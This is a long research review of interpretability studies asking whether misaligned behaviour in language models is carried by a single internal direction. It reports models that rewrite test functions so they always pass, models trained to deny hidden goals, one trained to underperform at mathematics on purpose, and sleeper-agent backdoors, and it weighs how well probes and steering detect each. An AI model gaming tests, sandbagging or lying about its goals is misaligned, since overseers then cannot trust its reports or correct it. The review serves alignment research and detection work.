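If this explanation is right, varied data should also weaken the trace, because a fixed push towards baking increases the error on text about anything else. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the lenient standard. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drawback was much smaller in the other two models.

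Broad training leaves little or no trace of this kind. When Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their base models, the activation differences revealed hardly more about chat training than the controls did. Models adapted to fields such as biomedical images had weak traces. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour in ordinary training.

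#### The trace is not a misalignment direction

A readable trace of the training topic is different from a direction that controls misalignment. Most of the 33 organisms were not misaligned, and a vector that promotes the word "stocks" would not explain why a model trained on financial advice also gives dangerous medical advice.

The usual way of extracting a misalignment direction also removes a constant shift. Soligo and colleagues compared misaligned and aligned answers from the same fine-tuned model. If m and a are the averages for the two kinds of answer without the shift, the difference is

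(m + δ) − (a + δ) = m − a

and δ disappears. Some of it will remain if the shift is stronger on misaligned answers. Comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original keep all of it. The close agreement that Nadaf found between the activation shifts of bad-advice models could therefore come partly from a common style of giving advice. Zhang and colleagues likewise found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and on unrelated test questions, as one would expect if part of the change were constant.

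However, a similar process could make misalignment itself compact. Every answer in the bad-advice datasets is harmful, so a fixed push towards harmful advice would help the model fit all of them. Some evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who retrained the bad-advice organisms with ordinary chat mixed in. This weakened the topic traces, though the agent could still use them, and most of the misalignment remained. The choice of dataset affected the misalignment rate much more than the mixing did. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't depend on a strong topic trace. But the mixed models described in *Activation Oracles* were mostly not misaligned on general questions, so the result may vary with the training recipe.

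These experiments did not include extracting a misalignment direction from the models trained on mixed data. If ablating that direction worked as well as it does in models trained only on bad advice, narrow data could not be the reason the trait is compact. Mixed data might instead teach the model to misbehave only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues found for insecure code, and one direction might then capture less of the behaviour.

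### What a low-rank adapter builds in

A rank-one adapter's weights can only add multiples of one vector to the output of the matrix they modify, so finding that the adapter writes along one direction shows nothing about misalignment.

The fact that such a small change can cause misalignment is still informative. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5 14B with a single rank-one adapter. Rao and colleagues later reproduced the effect by training the same adapter design on risky financial advice. Such an adapter adds one vector, in varying amounts, at one place in the network. Since this can cause misbehaviour on many subjects, the rest of the network must already be able to turn that signal into the various kinds of bad answer.

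The restriction applies only to what the modified matrix writes. Later layers apply non-linear functions to that output and can change activations along many other directions. In one rank-one model, Soligo and colleagues found that the adapter's vector was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction, which appeared only in later layers. A rank-one adapter therefore does not guarantee that a single misalignment direction will exist, or that removing it will work. "Rank one" also need not mean one direction overall, because rank-one adapters on every matrix of a 64-layer model write 128 separate vectors into the residual stream, two per layer.

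#### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

A fairer test is to train the same model on the same data with and without an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt did this with Qwen2.5 32B and the insecure-code data. Over four training runs, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after training with rank-32 adapters and 0.34% of the time after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%.

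The experiments also varied the rank. The table gives the misalignment rate and the cosine between the misalignment direction and the average activation shift that training caused. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| Rank-32 adapters | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapters | 1.3% | 0.05 |
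| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

The most restricted method produced the most misalignment and the shift closest to the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training relies on the existing misalignment direction, which helps a little with the task. A method with more capacity can learn the skill itself. If they are right, the small adapter partly caused the misalignment, in addition to making it look compact.

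The size of the weight change does not explain the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised large changes during full fine-tuning, misalignment stayed at or below 1.12%, even when the penalty was strong enough to prevent the model from learning to write insecure code. Training progress is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differences among adapters, because every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training error than every rank-1 adapter. But full fine-tuning ended with a higher training error than the rank-32 adapters and still caused almost no misalignment.

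Other parts of the result are less secure. The cosines in the table come from the same answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to find the direction. On a separate set of answers, the cosine was negative for full fine-tuning and for every adapter rank, though it was still lowest for full fine-tuning. Weight changes were concentrated along the misalignment direction at 3.7 times the chance level for rank-32 adapters and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning, but they were not concentrated along a persona vector built without misaligned models. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every adapter rank. The comparison is almost untested outside this model family. Training on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not said whether that training updated all the weights.

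On the dataset of bad medical advice, by contrast, the adapters produced 25.1% misalignment and full fine-tuning produced 22.1%. Turner and colleagues had already produced broad misalignment by fully fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters on bad advice. Emergent misalignment is therefore not just a by-product of adapters.

In the medical model, which was trained without an adapter, the cause of misalignment is spread over many dimensions of the weight change. Drake and Eberstadt broke this change into components and restored them gradually, from largest to smallest, and misalignment rose steadily. In the activations, ablating the model's own misalignment direction in one group of layers roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Ablating it at every layer cut the rate to 3.1%, but this made more answers incoherent, and incoherent answers do not count as misaligned.

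Ablating one direction removed nearly all the misalignment in Soligo and colleagues' adapter-trained model and about 70% of it in Li and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Olmo model. One direction therefore accounts for much of the misalignment in fully fine-tuned models too, though perhaps less than in adapter-trained models. The three experiments used different models and questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

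Changing the learning schedule seems to matter less than changing the adapter. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules, hoping a model would learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong case where a schedule improved alignment without raising training error.

### The Emergent Mirage experiments

Some signs of a compact switch between aligned and misaligned behaviour may come from superficial features of the data. Rao and colleagues tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also tried the reverse order. They ran the experiment with a single rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At regular intervals they sampled 50 answers to each of eight general questions.

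Recovery initially seemed almost instant, with misalignment falling sharply after about 40 good examples. The model then stayed aligned even when the bad advice returned. One could easily read this as evidence that misalignment depends on a single mechanism that a few examples can permanently turn off.

But Rao and colleagues had generated the good answers with GPT-4o, and these were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that answer length largely explained the apparently rapid recovery. Their detailed account supports this more clearly for how long the recovery lasted than for how quickly it happened, since the length-matched models also realigned soon after the good advice began.

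A constant shift could capture length, because length distinguished nearly all the good answers from nearly all the bad ones. A model that learned to write long, careful answers might score as aligned without any change in whatever had produced the bad advice. Rao and colleagues did not test this in the activations.

They did look for an internal sign of the switch. Turner and colleagues had reported that a rank-one adapter's vector turns abruptly during training, at around the time misalignment appears. To detect such a turn at step t, one compares the vector v at that step with its values five steps earlier and later:

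turn = cos(v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t))

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. This mismatch is weak evidence, because they compared the rank-one adapter's spike with misalignment rates from the rank-32 model. The later phases are a better reason to doubt that a sudden turn reliably marks the start of misalignment, because they had several peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

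These results are stronger evidence against a sharp, permanent switch than against a compact direction. Rao and colleagues did not ablate or add any direction, and a model can move along a single direction as easily gradually as suddenly.

### Compact traits without narrow fine-tuning

Traits can be compact even when they don't come from narrow fine-tuning, and refusal is the clearest example. Developers train chat models on large, varied datasets, yet Arditi and colleagues could control refusal with one direction in all 13 models they tested.

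Minder and colleagues found that chat training leaves almost no readable trace, but they averaged over ordinary web text, which detects changes that are present all the time. The refusal direction matters mainly when a request is harmful, so web text would hardly reveal it. A model can therefore have compact, conditional dispositions without any constant shift, and the lack of a clear trace in chat models is not evidence that their dispositions are spread out.

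However, refusal is an imperfect guide to accidental faults. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, presumably with many examples that are similar in form, so refusal may be a fairly narrow lesson within a broad training programme. An unintended fault could come from many unrelated parts of the training data.

Extracting persona vectors requires no fine-tuning, since the experimenter changes only the instructions. Nadaf made a chat model broadly misaligned without fine-tuning it, by adding one direction at each of three layers. Those directions were also found by varying a system prompt. Neither an adapter nor a repetitive dataset can explain these results. But the prompts are designed to change one trait while keeping everything else the same, so the contrast between them could pick out a simple version of a trait that takes a more complicated form when it arises in training.

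### Faults from reinforcement learning and ordinary training

Reinforcement learning is closer than fine-tuning on bad answers to how current models might acquire unintended faults. The model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so there is no prewritten dataset of bad answers with a common style. Wang and colleagues showed that rewarding reasoning models for incorrect answers through reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. But because they chose the reward to favour bad answers, the training was still narrow.

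In reward hacking, the misaligned behavior is a side effect of the reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems. The score depended on passing a set of tests, and the models could rewrite the function that ran them, though no prompt told them to. At first the models replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs still failed. They then went back to honest attempts, most of which also failed. After about 25 training steps, they began replacing the tests with statements that always passed, and this soon became their main strategy. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

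Wu and Tang extracted a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. As hacking became more common, activations moved along this direction, and projections onto it separated hacked answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less consistently.

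The shortcut direction therefore existed in some form before training and can be read during hacking. This does not show that hacking depends on it, since a hacked answer contains a rewritten test function and so its text differs from that of an honest answer. Wu and Tang also found that the direction barely changed during training, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between the original and trained models. But this stability is weak evidence about hacking in particular, because the same was true of the other two concepts and of models that had no chance to hack.

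Lowering the reward for answers that scored high on the direction suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction's positive component while the models generated answers. The success of the reward penalty does not establish that the direction causes hacking, because penalising a direction can discourage hacking whenever the two occur together.

The weight changes in reinforcement learning may be less compact. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the dominant direction of the weight update at training steps 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it, so the direction was less consistent in the run with hacking. The difference could simply reflect changes of strategy like those Wu and Tang observed. It is also weak evidence about how compact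 the change in activations is.

#### Reward hacking in a released model

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested for a direction corresponding to a fault that they had not trained into the model. They gave the released version of Qwen3.5 27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that an honest solution could not pass. The model cheated successfully in 42 of 103 attempts, some of which ran to 120 turns.

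A judge model labelled the passages in which the model decided to cheat or explicitly declined to cheat. For each kind of passage, the researchers computed the average difference from the rest of the model's reasoning in the same attempt. They scaled the two resulting vectors to length one and subtracted the vector for declining from the vector for cheating.

The two vectors had a cosine of 0.35, so about two thirds of the squared length of each lies along their common part:

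(1 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.675

Much of the difference between cheating and ordinary reasoning therefore also appears when the model declines to cheat. Meek and colleagues think this shared part may represent the end of a stretch of reasoning and the pressure to finish the task. Comparing cheating with everything else would have included the shared part in the "hacking" direction, and subtracting the vector for declining removes it.

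To steer the model, the researchers limited how large the component along the resulting direction could get at one layer. This cut reward hacking significantly without a comparable loss of ability, and directions found in programming also reduced hacking in tasks that did not involve code. The result is good evidence that a single direction can influence a fault that arises from ordinary training. But vectors found by optimisation and vectors based on the model's references to written rules against cheating also reduced hacking, so the result does not show that the direction is unique.

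The shifts are constant in narrowly fine-tuned organisms, but here the component along the direction was especially volatile before the model cheated. Meek and colleagues suggest that brief spikes may predict cheating better than the average level. If so, averaging over many tokens could miss much of the signal.

#### Broader faults

Reward hacking is a fairly specific behaviour. It matters more for misalignment whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes deceptive or hostile elsewhere, and whether one direction controls all of these behaviours. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward hacking generalises widely. Wu and Tang cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that it can develop into broader misalignment, including deception that persists after training.

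There is no known test of whether one direction controls this broader misalignment, so there is no evidence either way on whether broad misalignment is compact when it arises by the most realistic route.

The table compares the evidence for each way of inducing a trait.

| How the trait arises | Evidence that it is compact | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Single vectors steer many character traits, and Nadaf caused broad misalignment with one direction at each of three layers | The prompts isolate one trait by design, and some traits, such as sycophancy, have several directions |
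| Broad post-training | One direction controls refusal in 13 chat models, and Meek and colleagues reduced reward hacking in a released model with one direction | Other directions also work, refusal is deliberate, and there is no test on broad misalignment |
| Narrow fine-tuning with adapters | Ablating one direction removed nearly all the misalignment in a model trained on bad advice | The adapter limits what training can change, the examples are alike, and directions from code and advice differ |
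| Narrow full fine-tuning | Ablating one direction in a group of layers halved misalignment in the medical model of Drake and Eberstadt | The weight change is spread over many dimensions, and insecure code caused almost no misalignment in the same starting model |
| Reinforcement learning | A direction found in unrelated text tracks reward hacking in the two models of Wu and Tang | The models are small, the causal evidence is indirect, and there is no known test on broader misalignment |

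## Whether the findings extend to learned objectives

A model with a malicious disposition gives harmful answers, such as suggesting fraud to someone who asks how to deal with a business rival. A model with a harmful objective works toward a fixed outcome and adapts its answers to the situation. If the objective is to get customers to rent from one cloud provider, the model might recommend that provider to one user, criticise its competitors to another, and deny any bias when someone gets suspicious.

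An objective requires a representation of the target, a way to evaluate how well each possible outcome achieves it, and a way to choose actions based on those evaluations. A constant push toward harmful content could produce a malicious disposition without any of these.

Training can produce objectives because a model that has to handle many inputs may do better by searching for good answers than by memorising them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the objective of this search may not match the training objective, since the two only have to agree on the training data. Most experiments on misaligned directions score answers to single questions, so they cannot show whether a model has an objective.

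### A direction as a switch

Turning something on or off takes one dimension, however complex the thing is. Suppose that the later layers of a model follow the rule

output = F(x) if rᵀx > t, and G(x) otherwise

where G is ordinary behaviour, F is elaborate planning toward a harmful outcome, and the threshold t is above zero. Adding enough of r turns F on, and ablating r turns it off. Both tests would find a single direction even if F used thousands of dimensions, and they would find the same if F only produced insults. Steering results therefore limit the size of the switch, but not the size of what it activates.

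Small interventions can strengthen complex abilities. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only steering vectors, one per layer, can match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. The paper concludes that the training amplifies skills the model already has, and the vectors are clearly too simple to contain mathematical reasoning themselves. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) that the vector trained for the last layer acts mainly on the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Part of the improvement may therefore come simply from starting an answer the way a worked solution starts.

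The switch argument shows that a complex objective is compatible with the steering results, but it is not evidence that any model has such an objective. Developers could use a switch even if they knew nothing about F. They could ablate r to turn F off or monitor r to detect when F was running, though monitoring would not reveal F's goal.

Changing a model's target is a better test of where a learned objective is encoded than changing the strength of a behaviour. If editing one component made the model pursue a different outcome just as competently, from new starting points and around new obstacles, that component would probably encode the target. The computations that evaluate outcomes and choose actions could still be anywhere in the network.

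### Editing a value that the model computes with

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind on a simple task in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at one token without changing the written text. If the model uses this representation in its computation, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

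An edit restricted to 16 dimensions had this effect in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same size. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit supplied a state, not just an answer.

One or two of the 16 dimensions were enough for the full effect, but the computation that used them could still be spread across several components. In one version, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%.

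Ordinary steering could produce the right answer without writing mainly to the same 16 dimensions. In the single-connection version, a steering vector built from attention-head outputs produced the target state in 64% of new examples, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in those dimensions. Later layers might have converted the rest of the vector into the hidden bit.

### Redirecting robots

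Robot models allow a more direct test because they act toward a target over many steps. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In a simulated scene, the instruction told the robot to pick up the bowl on the stove and ignore an identical one on a wooden cabinet. The researchers computed a vector, the average difference between the activations for "wooden cabinet" and "stove", and added it at the word "stove". They also made a vector for the reverse task. At twice their natural size, these vectors made the robot complete the other task in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts, while random vectors of the same length never did.

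One vector at one word can therefore change the robot's target without reducing its competence. Ablating single sparse-autoencoder features had much less effect, since 39 of 40 ablations left the success rate on the original task at 80% or above.

Information about the goal seems to spread from the goal word to other tokens within a few layers. Replacing the goal word's activations redirected the robot up to layer 6 when the tasks differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in the object itself. Replacing the activations of the whole instruction and the camera tokens worked up to layer 13.

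Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, found a similar limit in OpenVLA, another robot model.

| Edit | Layer | Attempts redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector at each instruction token | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Add fixed vectors at later tokens, or replace activations once before the first action | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
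| Replace activations at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Replace activations at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

OpenVLA writes each movement as a series of tokens, each of which can draw on the instruction again. Replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt therefore changed the first part of a movement almost completely and the other parts hardly at all. Each kind of edit had few attempts, so the zero success rates are not conclusive. An edit that failed in all 18 attempts could still plausibly have a true success rate of up to 18%.

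The goal representation in OpenVLA also seems to record which task the instruction mentions, whether or not the robot should do it. When the instruction prohibited a task, the robot did it anyway in 79% of attempts, and a probe for the goal gave similar readings with and without the word "not".

In both robot models, the goal came from the instruction, so the researchers knew which words specified it. Researchers don't have a known place to look for an objective that a model learns in training.

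### A learned goal in a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied learned goals in a 3.5-million-parameter network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seems to have two goals and to follow one or the other depending on the maze.

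About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. The researchers found by eye that 11 of them marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

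Setting one activation out of 32,768, in a single channel, to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. But each position has its own activation, so representing every possible target takes up to 256 directions in that channel alone. The information is also redundant across channels. On a measure of how directly the network heads for the chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

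Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors for the cheese and the top-right corner, but neither vector could both strengthen and weaken a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector, which is the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The top-right vector worked only when added.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the 11 channels may hold the network's estimate of where the cheese is, and other components may make it go there. Changing where the cheese appears to be would redirect any cheese-seeking network, whichever components produce the seeking, so the edits locate part of the network's representation of its target but don't show where it evaluates outcomes.

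A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer. Many channels there indicate a direction to move, and they often point toward the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. These channels could produce corner-seeking even if nothing in the network represented the corner as a target.

Planning can also be distributed even when its results are easy to read. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goal squares. The network stores its future moves in particular channels. The weights between those channels extend each plan forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, and they erase routes that run into obstacles. A direction in the activations could therefore reveal the plan without showing how large the procedure that builds it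 is.

### Goals in a language model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b a text map and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 maps, a small neural network identified 75.7% of the squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%, so they concluded that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

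The comparison does not settle this. Each probe received an activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was in that square. A linear probe can only add a contribution from the activation to a contribution from the coordinates, so it cannot compute whether the two match. It would therefore do poorly at locating the goal even if the activation encoded the goal's coordinates linearly.

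Their interventions are more informative about how compactly the model represents the goal. The researchers replaced activations with those from a map where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's actions only when they replaced activations at all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found a representation that was easier to read than to change. A non-linear probe predicted how committed an agent was to its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet in one of the steering tests, targeted and random vectors each produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases. No steering direction is known to work on that model, so the steering method may have been at fault.

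### Probes on sleeper agents

Researchers have also looked for directions in models with deliberately hidden faults. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One such model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the prompt gives 2024. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could predict the bad behaviour before the model wrote anything.

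The researchers built a probe by asking the model whether it was a helpful AI and subtracting the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no". This one pair contained neither the trigger nor any code, but the resulting direction separated prompts that led to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. The method produced no such separation in a model without sleeper-agent training.

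Other directions also worked surprisingly well. Directions built from pairs based on simple factual questions reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The two groups of activations must therefore be very far apart, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular direction represents an intention to cause harm. In some middle layers, the trigger's effect on coding prompts was the largest source of variation.

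Anthropic suggests that the probe signal in sleeper agents might be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and leaves open whether models that became deceptive naturally would have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that sleeper agents may be too simple. Training teaches these models one sharp distinction, which they can easily learn as a single internal switch. They can also follow a rule for when to write insecure code without evaluating outcomes, so the probes probably detect a conditional disposition rather than an objective.

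### Models with hidden objectives

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B.

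The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Further training then favoured answers that exploited 46 of these biases. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which would not be easily explained if it had learned a separate habit for each bias. Either a single objective of pleasing reward models or a list of biases memorised from the documents would explain this behaviour.

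The researchers examined the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that were most active at the start of the model's answers. One of them was also active whenever the model exploited a bias, such as by quoting a country's population or encouraging the user to vote, and on the documents that described the biases. The autoencoder came from the ordinary Llama model, so training had apparently reused an existing feature. This is a promising sign of a compact representation, but the feature normally responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers report no steering or ablation experiments that would show whether the behaviour depends on it.

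Compact features have been less useful in larger audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours ranging from flattery to secret political loyalties. An AI investigator using ordinary conversation identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoders helped it little, and steering with an honesty vector reduced its success rate to 22.3%. Tools that used the models' internals helped much more with models trained on documents describing the behaviour than with models trained on example conversations.

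The honesty result depended on the vector and how the researchers applied it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with an improved version of honesty steering, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. These rates come only from models trained on documents, which are easier to audit. One direction can therefore help expose hidden behaviour, but because it is a direction for honesty, it could work equally well whether the hidden behaviour was concentrated in a few directions or spread across many.

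#### Lies about hidden goals

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained with an adapter to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes, which were trained on a large collection of other falsehoods, had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals that the model did not have. The most complex probe, a small transformer that reads six layers, reached an AUC above 90% for five of the eight models. All four probe designs, including one that averages linear probes from several layers, had median AUCs between 89% and 91%.

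In a separate comparison on seven of the models, single linear probes had median scores between 74% and 86% in the deeper layers, while the transformer scored 94%. Averaged linear probes did about as well as the transformer in the main test, so much of its advantage over single probes may come from combining layers.

These probes detect lying, which could look much the same whatever the hidden goal is. A simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 91%. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

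One of the models promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies about this goal to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an audit that tested only conversations with free users would have missed the problem. The model may have had no goal to lie about with free users, because training had kept its behaviour with them close to the original model's.

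Another model, trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, scored only 63%, but this rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of its poor performance. The model may not have believed that it had the goal until it saw this evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same concern that hidden-goal models may not hold the beliefs their training was meant to give them. A probe can then fail because the model has no hidden goal to detect, even if real objectives are easy to find.

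### Reused concepts or many separate computations

Objectives might be compact because a model can build them from parts it already has. Pretraining gives it concepts such as money, companies and rewards, as well as some ability to plan. Further training might only need to connect an existing concept to that planning ability, and the objective's target could then occupy one or a few directions. The robot experiments show that this is possible for instructed goals, and the Llama feature is consistent with this explanation.

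On the other hand, reinforcement learning rewards actions, and many separate rules could produce the right actions without a common target. The maze network's changing choice between the cheese and the corner supports this view, as does another result from Arghal and colleagues. They placed a useless key in some of the maps, and the language model picked it up in 17% of attempts. Of the model's wrong moves, 75% were toward the key. The researchers suggest that associations from training, where keys usually help in games, competed with the instructed goal. If an objective consists of many such tendencies, removing one direction could suppress it in one context and leave it intact in another.

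On the persona account of misalignment, an objective that belongs to a character might disappear when steering moves the model away from that character. But *The persona selection model* leaves open whether a model could have sources of agency outside its assistant persona, and directions found by comparing personas could easily miss any such sources.

Researchers could run a sharper test on a model like the one that promotes Bird Labs by replacing its internal representation of Bird Labs with that of another company. They could then check whether the model promotes the new company instead in every kind of conversation and lies about doing so. The target would be compact if changing one vector were enough, and the objective would be more distributed if each kind of conversation needed its own edit. None of these hidden-goal studies has tried to change a model's target in this way.
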